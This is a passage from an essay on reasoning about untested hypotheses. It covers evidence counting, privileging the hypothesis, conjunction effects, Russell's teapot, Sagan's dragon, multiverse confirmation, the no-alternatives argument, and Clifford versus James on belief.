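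There are good arguments for the permissive standard. If every belief needs a good reason, and our reasons are themselves beliefs, then those reasons need reasons too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* shows how this regress starts even with the belief that a cat is on a mat. The permissive standard avoids it by letting us start from the beliefs we already have. Caution can also make us miss truths. W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, and William James replied that we want to believe truths as well as avoid errors, so how much error to risk is partly up to us. Van Fraassen adds that nobody could have reached our present high opinion of the theories of Darwin, Einstein and Bohr without going far beyond the evidence.

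But permission to believe S is of very little use in an argument, because the same rule permits other people to disbelieve it. The rule does at least avoid the contradiction in Leibniz's presumption, under which everyone had to accept both sides. Van Fraassen's own example is the belief in laws of nature, which he rejects. He grants that philosophers who hold it aren't irrational, but says this gives nobody else a reason to agree with them.

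He does not think every belief is acceptable, either. He imagines a friend, Peter, who says he saw a flying saucer yesterday and therefore believes in reincarnation. Peter may have broken no rule of logic, but we can still call him reckless or foolish, as we could if he had built a house that way.

The philosopher Ted Poston defends a related view, epistemic conservatism. Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, a discussion of his work, quotes him as holding that believing a proposition "confers some positive merit" on it. Critics find it odd that someone's reason for thinking the cat is on the mat could be that they think so. Even if Poston is right, conservatism would support both people who already believe S and people who deny it, but not anyone undecided.

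Besides believing or denying S, we can suspend judgement, or hold a credence of, say, 2% and look for more evidence. Suspending judgement doesn't mean giving S a 50% chance, since nobody can consistently give 50% to each of three rival explanations.

Van Fraassen suggests checking credences against the facts. Suppose you announce a probability of rain every morning. Your forecasts are perfectly calibrated if it rains on 75% of the days when you said 75%, and the same holds for every other probability you announce. By this test, someone who gives 60% to every unrefuted hypothesis is perfectly calibrated only if 60% of them are true.

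### Counting the rivals

Suppose that several hypotheses exclude one another, so that at most one is true. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If k of them each have a probability of at least p, then

$$kp \le 1, \quad \text{so} \quad k \le \frac{1}{p}$$

Among 1,000 mutually exclusive hypotheses that no one has refuted, at most one can have a probability above 50%, and at least 900 must be below 1%. Being unrefuted therefore isn't enough to make any of them probable. One of them could still have a 90% chance of being true, but only if something else distinguishes it from the others.

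Only rival claims must have probabilities that add up to no more than 1. Magnetic monopoles could exist and protons could also decay, so both claims could be probable at once. Anyone who assigns a 1% probability to each of a thousand unrefuted claims that don't compete should expect about ten of them to be true, and can check whether similar claims have turned out true that often in the past.

Listing the possible outcomes, whether two or a thousand, doesn't make them equally likely. A commenter on the blog post *Privileging the Hypothesis* recalls a Daily Show report in which a survivalist said that the Large Hadron Collider would either destroy the Earth or not, so the chance was about 50%. The interviewer later asked whether the two of them, both men, should try to repopulate the planet if everyone else died. When the survivalist said that this was impossible, the interviewer used the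 same reasoning and replied that they would either produce a baby or not.

### The evidence needed to single out one hypothesis

If a million rival hypotheses are equally probable, it takes about 20 bits of evidence to make one of them as likely as not, and about seven more to make it 99% probable. Each bit doubles the odds on a hypothesis. The odds start at 1 to 999,999, and twenty doublings multiply them by 1,048,576, which makes them slightly better than even.

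In a blog post, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a murder case to show how people single out a hypothesis without enough evidence, a mistake he calls privileging the hypothesis. The police in a city of a million people have no witnesses and no fingerprints. A detective suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it. The detective doesn't claim that Mortimer is guilty, but singling him out from a million people should already have required most of the evidence needed to convict him.

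Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy as a murder suspect, one brown-haired, one black-haired and one blonde. A witness then reports that the killer had brown hair, and the police conclude that Mortimer, the only brown-haired suspect, did it. If 300,000 people in the city have brown hair, the witness's report has raised the probability that he did it only from one in a million to one in 300,000, which is less than two bits of evidence.

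Yudkowsky gives a similar calculation for a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond. It takes 27 bits of evidence to narrow them to about ten, and only four more for a better than even chance of picking the right one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to get a hypothesis onto the shortlist. Someone who defends S by saying that nobody has refuted it has usually put S on the shortlist already, and we should ask what evidence justified that.

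Sometimes there is a good reason to single out one hypothesis. One commenter points out that if a tradition thousands of years old says that a certain site was Nazareth, it is reasonable to look there first. A local tradition is more likely to name a site if the site is the right one, so the tradition is evidence. A suggestion from an expert with relevant experience is evidence for the same reason. A name that the detective picked at random has no such support.

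Yudkowsky's accusation is less convincing when nobody knows how many rival hypotheses there are. He makes it against physicists who think that measuring a quantum system makes it collapse into a single outcome, rather than every outcome happening, as in the many-worlds view. Scott Aaronson conceded to him that no concrete evidence favoured collapse, but said that some might turn up and that many-worlds had yet to explain the Born rule. Yudkowsky answered that there must be a trillion better ways to explain the rule, but nobody has listed even a hundred. Commenters also objected that the single-world view had been standard until recently, and that evidence against collapse needn't favour many-worlds, since the wave function may be only a tool for calculating probabilities.

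His warning about doubt is more widely useful. When biologists disagree about a point, their doubt is about which natural account is correct, so it gives hardly any support to the idea of a designer. Creationists sometimes conclude from such disagreements that intelligent design may be right, and defenders of S argue the same way when they say that physics is incomplete. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the present theory in some field is badly wrong. That 5% is divided among all the alternatives, so if there are fifty equally good ones, each gets 0.1%.

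### What each detail costs

A hypothesis with more parts has more ways to be false. If S requires ten things to happen, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all ten is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11%. Every step looks like a good bet, and anyone who checks them one at a time will find no weak point. Yudkowsky's principle of burdensome details is that each part of a belief needs its own support.

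People can also misuse this calculation, since almost any event looks improbable if we split it into enough steps and are slightly pessimistic about each. If each of the ten steps has a 95% chance instead of 80%, the total rises from about 11% to 60%. There may also be other ways to reach the same result. Five independent routes, each with about an 11% chance, give a 43% chance that at least one succeeds. The ten-step figure is the probability of one path, so it applies to S only if S requires that path.

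Adding details to a hard-to-test hypothesis can make it easier to test, but also makes it less probable. "Protons decay" must be at least as probable as "protons decay into a positron and a pion, with a half-life below 10^35 years", because the second claim implies the first. But only the second specifies what experimenters should look for and when they can stop. Defenders of a hypothesis can add details when critics call it untestable and drop them when critics call it improbable, but no single version is both as testable as the detailed one and as probable as the vague one.

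### Giving every possibility some probability

Defenders of S sometimes appeal to the principle that anything possible should have a probability above zero. Philosophers call this principle regularity. Statisticians have a similar rule, Cromwell's rule, which Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

The rule is justified because evidence multiplies the prior odds, and zero times anything is zero. If you give S no chance at all, no evidence could change your mind, even a detection that everyone else accepts.

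But the rule doesn't say how far above zero the probability should be. One in a million satisfies it, and so does one in 10^30. The practical difference is large, because it takes about 20 bits of evidence to raise the first to even odds and about 100 to raise the second. The levitating sleeper satisfies the rule too. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post draws the natural conclusion that if nothing has a probability of zero, then calling something possible tells us nothing about it in particular. (Whether a tiny probability can justify action when the stakes are huge is a separate question.)

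Not every possibility can have a probability above zero, as regularity requires. By the counting argument, at most two exact values of the proton's half-life can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Going through these groups in order would list every value with a probability above zero. But no list, even an infinite one, can contain all the real numbers, so nearly all exact values must have a probability of zero. Some philosophers respond by allowing infinitely small probabilities. Physicists avoid the problem by asking for the probability of a range of values.

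### What does raise a prior probability

The most useful guide to a prior is usually a base rate, meaning how often claims of the same kind have proved true. In the murder example, if people who knew the victim commit half of such killings and this victim knew 200 people, each of them starts at about 1 in 400, which is 2,500 times the figure for a random resident. That supplies eleven of the twenty bits before anyone has examined the alley. For S, the base rate might come from how earlier schemes for signalling faster than light turned out.

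Simpler hypotheses also tend to be more probable, partly because there are fewer of them. Suppose we write each hypothesis as a string of yes-or-no choices. There are about a million strings of 20 choices, and if they describe rival hypotheses, their average probability can't be more than about one in a million. Each further choice halves this limit. The argument holds only on average, so a long hypothesis can still be probable if the evidence for it is good. The length of a hypothesis also depends on the language we write it in. Simplicity is different from beauty, which misled people about the limits of multiplication.

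S also deserves a higher prior if it fits mechanisms we already understand. The B⁰ meson's decay into two muons fit them, but Dirac's monopole did not. A claim that needs a new mechanism has a lower prior because the mechanism is an extra detail that must also be true.

People also argue that S deserves more credence because it would explain so much. Explanatory power can count in favour of a hypothesis, but van Fraassen shows that it is self-defeating to follow a fixed rule of adding a bonus for it after counting the evidence. In his example, a die's chance of showing an ace is equally likely to be 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. After four aces in a row, Bayes' rule gives an 87% chance of another. Peter, who adds a bonus for the best explanation, would say 90%.

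Before the first toss, a friend sells Peter three bets at prices that he considers fair, for a total of $1,371.72:

- The first pays $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth isn't.
- The second pays $1,300 if the first four tosses aren't all aces.
- The third pays $300 if they are.

If the first four tosses aren't all aces, Peter collects $1,300. If they are, he collects $300 and sells the first bet back for $1,000, a fair price now that he thinks it has a 10% chance of paying. Either way he ends up with $1,300, a loss of $71.72 that he could have worked out before he started.

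Peter could have avoided this by giving explanatory hypotheses a higher prior from the beginning. Van Fraassen still allows people to adopt a new theory if they haven't committed to a rule for doing so, since nobody can plan bets around a change that nobody foresaw. Having no such rule protects them from a guaranteed loss, but it isn't evidence that the new theory is true.

### From "can" to "probably"

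Experiments suggest that ordinary language makes it easy to move from possible to probable without noticing. In four experiments in *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), people saw how some feature of a product varied and wrote natural sentences about it with "can" or "will". If laptop batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people say that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5, the top of the range, which very few batteries reach. In a fifth experiment, people agreed that "can" means possible, but took statements about what can happen to describe probable outcomes. So a speaker may use "can" for a rare outcome, and a listener may take it to be likely.

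In *The two faces of probability*, a lecture that looks back on this research, Teigen (2025) describes asking students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. Asked to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", 80% wrote $1,000. Asked next to complete "it is almost impossible to win...", they smiled and wrote $1,000 again. Both sentences are true of the top prize, but they give very different impressions of the odds.

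The word "possible" also makes people think of reasons why something might happen, while "not certain" makes them think of reasons why it might not. Teigen described two forecasters, one who said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was not quite certain. Two thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when he told another group that the price did reach $20, two thirds said the first forecaster had been more right.

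*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought that scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one with "a small probability", although the two phrases meant the same chance. So someone who says that S is possible and someone who says that it is unlikely may assign it the same probability.

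Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found that people used "can" for the highest values in climate projections and believed that those values had a substantial chance of occurring. The result held in Norwegian and English, and for "could", "may" and "possible". Juanchich and Sirota (2017), in *How much will the sea level rise?*, showed people a chart of projected sea-level rises by 2100 and asked them to complete the sentence "It is possible that the sea will rise ... inches". On average, the values people chose appeared in about 25% of the projections, but the same people estimated the chance of those rises at about 58%.

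Someone who wrote 14 inches may have meant *at least* 14 inches, but this probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The share of projections at or above the chosen values averaged 50%, so on that reading people were only eight points too high. However, when Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) tested this idea with other predictions in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, only a minority of people read the predictions as upper or lower limits, and those who did gave no higher probabilities than the rest.

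Their other experiments were all preregistered. In one, 114 British participants could choose both the number and the probability word, and only 15% chose an extreme value. Most chose the value that had occurred most often and called it "likely" or "expected". On average they put its chance at 64%, though it had occurred about 30% of the time. A repeat with 121 Americans gave much the same result. In a further experiment, the few people who chose "unlikely", "possible" or "certain" were more drawn to extreme values than other participants were, but overestimated the chances less. There were only 9 of these people in one task and 17 in the other.

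"Can" and "possible" do lead people to name rare outcomes, but people also overestimate probabilities with other wording, seemingly whenever they single out one outcome and then have to say how probable it is. In another of the experiments, 225 people chose a range of outcomes. Their estimates of how many batteries had lasted that long followed the chart closely (correlation 0.85), but their estimates of the chance that a battery would last that long followed it much less closely (0.44). They could read the chart, but they didn't work out the chance from the counts.

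### Imagining, explaining and adding detail

Thinking about how something could happen also makes it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 students just before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Although they had learned nothing new about either candidate, those who had imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who had imagined Ford winning did.

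Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed many studies and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He proposes that they do this task by temporarily assuming the hypothesis is true and seeing how well it fits the evidence, which changes what information they look for and how they weigh the evidence, and leads them to neglect the alternatives. If so, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it. Tešić and Hahn report that later research has consistently found that giving an explanation has this effect.

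This matters for hypotheses that no known law forbids, because showing that S breaks no law usually means describing in detail how it would work, as Feynman did in his talk about arranging atoms and as physicists do when they work out what a tachyon would do. The exercise is worth doing because it can reveal contradictions. But if Koehler is right, people who work through it will become more confident in S even when they have found no direct evidence for it. Some added confidence is reasonable, since a successful check is some evidence, but their confidence may well rise by more than the check justifies.

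*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the classic experiment on added detail. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. They then judged whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. The description makes Linda sound like a feminist, so the added detail makes the statement fit her better.

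Critics reply that people may take "bank teller" in this question to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which could make their answer sensible. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* describes how Tversky and Kahneman tested this. They showed each person only one of the two statements, among others to rank by probability, so nobody could contrast them. People still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable. That supports the view that the added detail itself makes a story more convincing.

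The error is easier to reduce than the 85% figure suggests. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that far fewer people make it when the question asks how many people out of a group fit each description. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that it was less common when correct answers earned a small payment, and rarer still when people could discuss the question with one or two others. People seem able to understand the rule but overlook it when they judge alone, from a vivid description, with no reward for a correct answer.

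In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked some people to explain one possible outcome and others to explain two. Explaining a second plausible outcome reduced the bias caused by explaining only one, even if the second wasn't the opposite of the first. Anyone who has just heard a detailed account of how S could be true can likewise work out an equally detailed account of a rival, then ask how many more rivals there are.

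## Hypotheses that evidence cannot reach

People who are too confident in a testable hypothesis can discover their mistake by testing it. But when no observation anyone could make bears on a hypothesis, every likelihood ratio is 1, so credence in it stays at the prior, whether or not the prior was sensible.

The best-known example comes from Bertrand Russell's *Is There a God?* (1952), an article that a London magazine commissioned but never printed. Russell imagined claiming that a china teapot too small for any telescope to show orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but if he added that nobody may therefore doubt it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense.

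Suppose the odds that Russell's teapot exists start at 1 to a billion. An astronomer searches and finds nothing, which was certain to happen whether or not the teapot exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds are still 1 to a billion after a thousand such searches. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) contrasts the teapot with a person who says nothing when accused of having an affair. That silence is evidence of the affair, because people are more likely to deny a false accusation than a true one.

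Russell's teapot deserves a very low prior probability rather than even odds, even though no telescope can provide evidence about it. Potters make teapots on Earth, and in 1952 nobody had a rocket that could put one in orbit round the Sun, so there was no known way for a teapot to have got there.

A rule of accepting every claim until someone refutes it corrects its mistakes only when the claims can be tested. Suppose 10 of 1,000 testable claims are true, and each round of tests refutes 90% of the remaining false ones. Someone who accepts all the claims starts with 990 false beliefs and has 99 after one round, about 10 after two and about 1 after three. If the claims are untestable, all 990 false beliefs are permanent. The opposite rule, rejecting every claim until someone proves it, would mean never accepting the 10 true ones. Giving each claim a credence of 1% avoids both mistakes, but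 it requires a prior, and the default rule was supposed to make priors unnecessary.

### Incompatible claims and private reasons

Like Leibniz's presumption, the rule also permits claims that contradict one another. Nobody can refute the claim that exactly one teapot orbits between Earth and Mars and is blue, the claim that exactly one does and is white, or the claim that none does.

Sceptics sometimes answer that having no good reason for S is a reason against it. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that this reasoning can be sound. They assume that we don't know how many good arguments for S exist, and that a larger number would make S more probable and make us more likely to have found one. Finding none then lowers the probability of S.

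The same reasoning counts against the denial of S if nobody has found a good argument for the denial either. Someone who considers the lack of arguments on only one side is usually ignoring relevant evidence. The proof doesn't apply to Russell's teapot. If we already know that no good argument for the teapot is available, whether or not it exists, then we learn nothing from failing to find one.

When evidence can't decide what people believe, their beliefs depend on taste, interest or upbringing. Suppose Ann starts with even odds on a hypothesis and Ben starts at 1 to 999. Six independent results that each favour it ten to one bring Ann to a million to one and Ben to about a thousand to one, so both are nearly certain it is true. If every result instead has a likelihood ratio of 1, their odds never change and they will disagree forever.

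Russell pointed out that if people read about the teapot in ancient books and were taught as children that it exists, they would send doubters to a psychiatrist, or in earlier times to the Inquisitor. Such teaching would be no evidence for the teapot, since the people who wrote the books could not have seen it either. The local tradition about the site of Nazareth is different, because people who knew the place may have started it.

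Still, not every prior is a matter of taste. In *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018), the physicist Sean Carroll compares general relativity with a version in which gravity suddenly becomes repulsive in the year 2100. All the data so far fit both equally well, but sensible scientists think the second version is far less probable because it adds a complication that explains nothing.

### Rescue by amendment

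A testable claim can become untestable if its defender answers each proposed test with a new excuse. In *The Dragon In My Garage*, a chapter of *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan tells a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor sees no dragon, and Sagan explains that it is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but Sagan says the dragon floats. An infrared camera won't help either, because the dragon's fire gives off no heat. Sagan then asks how such a dragon differs from no dragon.

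Each excuse makes the claim less probable. Suppose the visitor starts with a generous credence of 1 in 1,000 that there is a dragon, and thinks that 1 dragon in 100 would be invisible, 1 in 10 of those would float, and 1 in 10 of the floating ones would breathe heatless fire.

| Test that finds nothing | Dragons that could still be there | Credence in any dragon |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | All kinds | 1 in 1,000 |
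| Looking | Invisible ones | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flour on the floor | Invisible ones that float | 1 in 1 million |
| Infrared camera | Invisible ones that float and breathe heatless fire | 1 in 10 million |

No further test can lower the probability that the dragon exists, but this does not help its owner's case. The only kind of dragon left is one that no test can detect, and its probability was already only 1 in 10 million before anyone opened the garage door. People make a mistake when they give that kind the credence they gave to dragons in general.

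Amending a theory after a failure is often the right thing to do. When Uranus did not move as Newton's law of gravity predicted, astronomers kept the law and proposed an unknown planet, and they found Neptune. They also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that failed because the law itself was wrong. Astronomers could test both proposals by looking for the planet with a telescope, whereas each of Sagan's excuses rules out a test without providing a new one.

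Carroll reports that the philosopher Karl Popper saw this pattern in Marxism, which he thought began as a science and became unfalsifiable as its predictions failed. Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, worry about supersymmetry, which gives each known kind of particle an undiscovered partner. The Large Hadron Collider had found no partners, and they complained that supporters could always say the partners were too heavy for it to produce. Nautilus' *Is It Time to Embrace Unverified Theories* quotes Peter Woit, a critic of string theory, saying that a theory can fail by making wrong predictions or by becoming an empty idea that predicts nothing.

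A theory that can fit any result is at a disadvantage against a more definite one. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A definite theory gives one of them a probability of 90%, and a flexible theory gives each of them 10%. If the favoured outcome occurs, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of the definite theory, and after five such results it is about 59,000. *Time to Quantify Falsifiability* (2015) concludes that a falsifiable theory that fits the data well will eventually beat an unfalsifiable rival unless the rival started with astronomically higher odds. This penalty doesn't apply to the teapot, because the same astronomy without a teapot predicts exactly the same results.

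### Support inherited from a tested theory

Some claims that nobody can test directly have strong support because they follow from tested theories. For example, general relativity describes the inside of a black hole, though nobody who went there could come back to report. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) defends using a well-tested theory even where nobody can test it. In cosmology, the multiverse is a set of regions beyond the observable universe where conditions, and perhaps even the local laws, are very different. The paper treats the multiverse in the same way, as a prediction of theories that people can in principle refute.

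If a theory implies a claim, the claim is at least as probable as the theory. But the evidence for a theory may bear on only part of it. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, describe an older account of evidence on which whatever confirms a theory also confirms the theory combined with any irrelevant claim, such as that pink dragons like raspberry marmalade. Suppose the theory has a probability of 10% and the marmalade claim an independent probability of 20%, so the combination has a probability of 2%. If an experiment raises the theory to 90%, the combination rises to 18%, but the marmalade claim stays at 20% because the experiment supports only the theory.

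The multiverse follows from several ideas combined. Carroll explains that in many models of cosmic inflation, the expansion ends in some regions and continues forever in others. String theory seems to allow an enormous number of different sets of local laws. Someone might give an 80% probability that inflation happened, 70% that it continues forever somewhere if it happened, and 20% that the laws vary between regions if it does continue forever. The full multiverse requires all three, so its probability is about 11%. Evidence that raised the probability of inflation to 99% would raise that of the multiverse only to about 14%, because it would have little effect on the other two probabilities.

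Observations in our own region can also bear on the multiverse. In 1987 Steven Weinberg argued that if the cosmological constant (the energy of empty space) varies across a multiverse, we should expect a non-zero value near the limits known at the time, because galaxies never form where it is too large. Many physicists expected instead that an unknown mechanism made it exactly zero. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which is easiest to explain if the constant isn't zero.

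For example, suppose the prior probabilities are 70% for a mechanism that makes the cosmological constant zero, 20% for one that makes it small, and 10% for the multiverse. Suppose also that the 1998 result had a probability of 0%, 30% and 50% under these theories. Multiplying gives 0%, 6% and 5%, so the multiverse's probability rises to 5/11, or about 45%. The result favors the multiverse over the other two theories combined by a likelihood ratio of 7.5, even though nobody observed another region.

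Ellis and Silk object that a multiverse could explain any value of the constant that astronomers observed, and that other theories can also explain why it isn't huge. The first objection goes too far if Weinberg's estimate is right, because astronomers would then be much more likely to observe some values than others. But Carroll concedes that nobody has settled how to calculate how often different conditions occur in an infinite multiverse. A figure such as the 50% above is a guess until someone does.

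Evidence about one physical system can also support a hypothesis about another. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off thermal radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting its counterpart in an ultracold gas that obeys similar equations. He said this confirmed Hawking's prediction, but the physicist Daniel Harlow called the work "an amusing feat of engineering".

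Both calculations assume that unknown physics at very high energies doesn't affect the radiation. Dardashti and Hartmann show that the disagreement depends on whether there is a common reason for that assumption to hold in both systems. If there is, the gas experiment is some evidence about black holes; otherwise, its likelihood ratio for black holes is 1.

### The no alternatives argument

When physicists can't test a theory, they sometimes trust it because nobody has found another that does the same job. String theorists argue this way, as did physicists who were fairly sure from the mid-1980s that the Higgs particle existed, long before experimenters detected it. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014), Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger prove that failing to find an alternative can raise a theory's probability.

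The obstacle to any such proof is that a theory about particles does not predict whether physicists will think of a rival. Dawid and colleagues connect the theory to the search for rivals through the number of alternatives that exist. Dardashti and Hartmann compare this connection to the one between yellow fingers and heart disease, where the first is evidence of the second only because smoking causes both.

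Let T be the claim that the theory fits all past and future observations. Let F be the fact that scientists have searched hard and found no alternative. Let Y be the number of alternatives that meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions. (A theory with one parameter changed doesn't count as an alternative.) The proof assumes:

- F bears on T only through Y. If we knew Y, then F would tell us nothing more about T.
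- A larger Y never makes T more probable.
- A larger Y never makes F more probable, and a harder problem never makes it less probable.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of Y.
- We are unsure about Y, and there are two values, both with some probability, where the smaller makes T more probable and, for at least one level of difficulty, also makes F more probable.

From these assumptions it follows that P(T|F) > P(T). To see why, leave difficulty aside, and let y_i be the probability that there are i alternatives. Let t_i and f_i be the probabilities of T and F in that case. Then

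$$P(T \text{ and } F) - P(T)P(F) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k} y_i\, y_k\,(t_i - t_k)(f_i - f_k)$$

Since neither t nor f ever rises as the number of alternatives grows, the two brackets never have opposite signs. So no term is negative, and the last assumption makes at least one positive. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided they aren't certain of it. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version that doesn't need the independence assumption.

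The theorem guarantees that the probability rises, but the rise may be tiny. Suppose a theory has an 80% chance of being right if it has no alternatives and a 10% chance if it has many. The effect of finding none then depends on two numbers that are hard to estimate:

| Prior probability that there are no alternatives | Chance that scientists would miss the alternatives if there were many | Probability of T before | Probability of T after |
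|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 57% |
| 50% | 95% | 45% | 46% |
| 1% | 50% | 10.7% | 11.4% |

The main objection is that nobody knows how many alternatives remain unconceived. Ellis and Silk write that "we cannot know that there are no alternative theories". Dawid and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to choose a prior for Y, and that a failed search may show only that the problem is too hard for present science. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the formal proof therefore can't guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors needed for a significant effect are plausible in a successful research field.

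Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the record of similar theories in the same research programme. If scientists repeatedly settled on a theory that later passed its tests, there were probably few alternatives each time. The suggestion is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of deciding which cases are similar. The Higgs mechanism concerned energies that a collider could reach, while string theory concerns energies far beyond the reach of any planned machine, so the success of the Higgs mechanism is only weak evidence for string theory.

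The quality of the search for alternatives matters too, just as the detection rate does in a search for an obstacle. Dardashti and Hartmann note that failure to find alternatives is informative only if scientists have tried to develop them, which they don't commonly do. According to *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), cautious scientists rarely claim that their theory has no alternatives. They usually say that it is the best available, which is a weaker premise.

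Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because those who think that only observations within a theory's subject matter can support it have no reason to grant that the number of unseen rivals affects its probability. But by the counting argument, the average probability of rival theories must fall as their number grows. An empiricist who knows nothing that sets the theory apart from its rivals should therefore grant that their number affects its probability.

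### The demand for a test

More generally, Ellis and Silk hold, with Popper, that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. They would ask a theory's supporters what evidence would persuade them to abandon it, and if the answer is none, they would not call the theory scientific. They suggest that journals could classify speculative work as mathematics, and they list elegant ideas that misled people for lack of data, such as Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices. They fear that relaxing the standard would help people who attack the science of climate and evolution.

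They are right that elegance has a poor record, but falsifiability is a doubtful defence against those attacks. Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* (2024) examines how the US National Academy of Sciences defended evolutionary theory and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defended climate science. Both relied throughout on inductive arguments from the evidence, a form of reasoning Popper rejected.

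Carroll replies to critics of the multiverse that hypotheses can be hard to test for different reasons. Some are compatible with every conceivable observation, and he agrees that these are useless. Others make definite claims that we will never be able to check, perhaps because they concern places so distant that light from them cannot reach us, or because a test would take an accelerator the size of the galaxy. Still others are testable only for some values of their parameters. For example, one model of the multiverse predicts circular marks in the oldest light in the sky if neighbouring regions collided with ours often enough. Astronomers have looked for these marks and can set limits on the model.

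Carroll is right that a claim nobody can check may be true, and that it would be a mistake to rule one out in advance. This is a reason to keep the multiverse on the list of hypotheses, but it doesn't show how probable the multiverse is. Carroll himself thinks that our credence might still be between 0.2 and 0.8 after a century of progress.

Part of the dispute concerns the word "confirm". Ellis and Silk take Dawid to say that physicists should treat string theory as valid. In the technical sense, evidence confirms a theory if it makes the theory more probable, even if the probability rises only from 1% to 5%. Dardashti and Hartmann say that nobody should accept a theory unless its probability is above 50%. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, by their account, would require 95%. A small rise may still be a reason to keep working on a theory.

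### Believing what evidence cannot settle

Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* argues that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence, which would rule out believing any answer to a question that evidence can never settle. The essay opens with a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is seaworthy. He talks himself out of his doubts, sends the ship to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford also thought that every unsupported belief, however trivial, makes people more credulous.

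William James answered him in 1896 in *The Will to Believe*. James agreed that evidence should decide wherever it can. Where it can't, he thought that people may follow their hopes, but only if the choice between two beliefs meets three conditions:

- It must be live, so that both beliefs strike the person as real possibilities. James expected his audience to find a choice between theosophy and Islam dead, and one between Christianity and agnosticism live.
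- It must be forced, with no way of avoiding it. A choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't forced, because you can stay at home.
- It must be momentous. His example was an invitation to join the explorer Fridtjof Nansen's expedition to the North Pole, which a person might receive only once.

When people defend a hypothesis by saying that no known law forbids it, the hypothesis seldom meets these conditions. A physicist can say she doesn't know whether tachyons exist and lose nothing by waiting. James himself thought that scientific questions rarely force a choice, so even his more permissive view offers little support for believing S before the evidence is in.

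James thought that religious belief met the conditions, because a person who waits for proof misses the benefits of faith as surely as one who disbelieves. His argument is hard to apply when several incompatible faiths promise benefits. In practice the first condition narrows the choice to familiar faiths. In Russell's imagined society, where every school teaches that the teapot exists, belief in it would be a live option. Russell also objected to James's related argument that people should believe in God because it makes them behave well. He replied that belief in Father Christmas is useful in the nursery, but no adult takes that as proof that Father Christmas is real.

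James's argument is strongest for beliefs that help make themselves true. In another essay he described a climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap. If confidence raises the climber's chance of success from 40% to 70%, he has a good reason to be confident. Believing in tachyons has no effect on whether they exist, but believing that someone could build a certain machine may help get it built, by keeping engineers at work on it. Engineers can also keep working on a machine they think has only a 5% chance of success, though, if it would be valuable enough.

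## Who has to prove what

Engineers can reasonably keep working on a machine that has a 5% chance of success, but anyone who wants others to believe that it will work needs much better evidence. How much evidence a claim needs depends on how probable it was initially and on what people will do if they accept it. *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* (Pigliucci and Boudry, 2013) distinguishes an evidential burden of proof, which falls on whoever defends the less probable claim, from a prudential burden, which depends on which mistake would do more harm.

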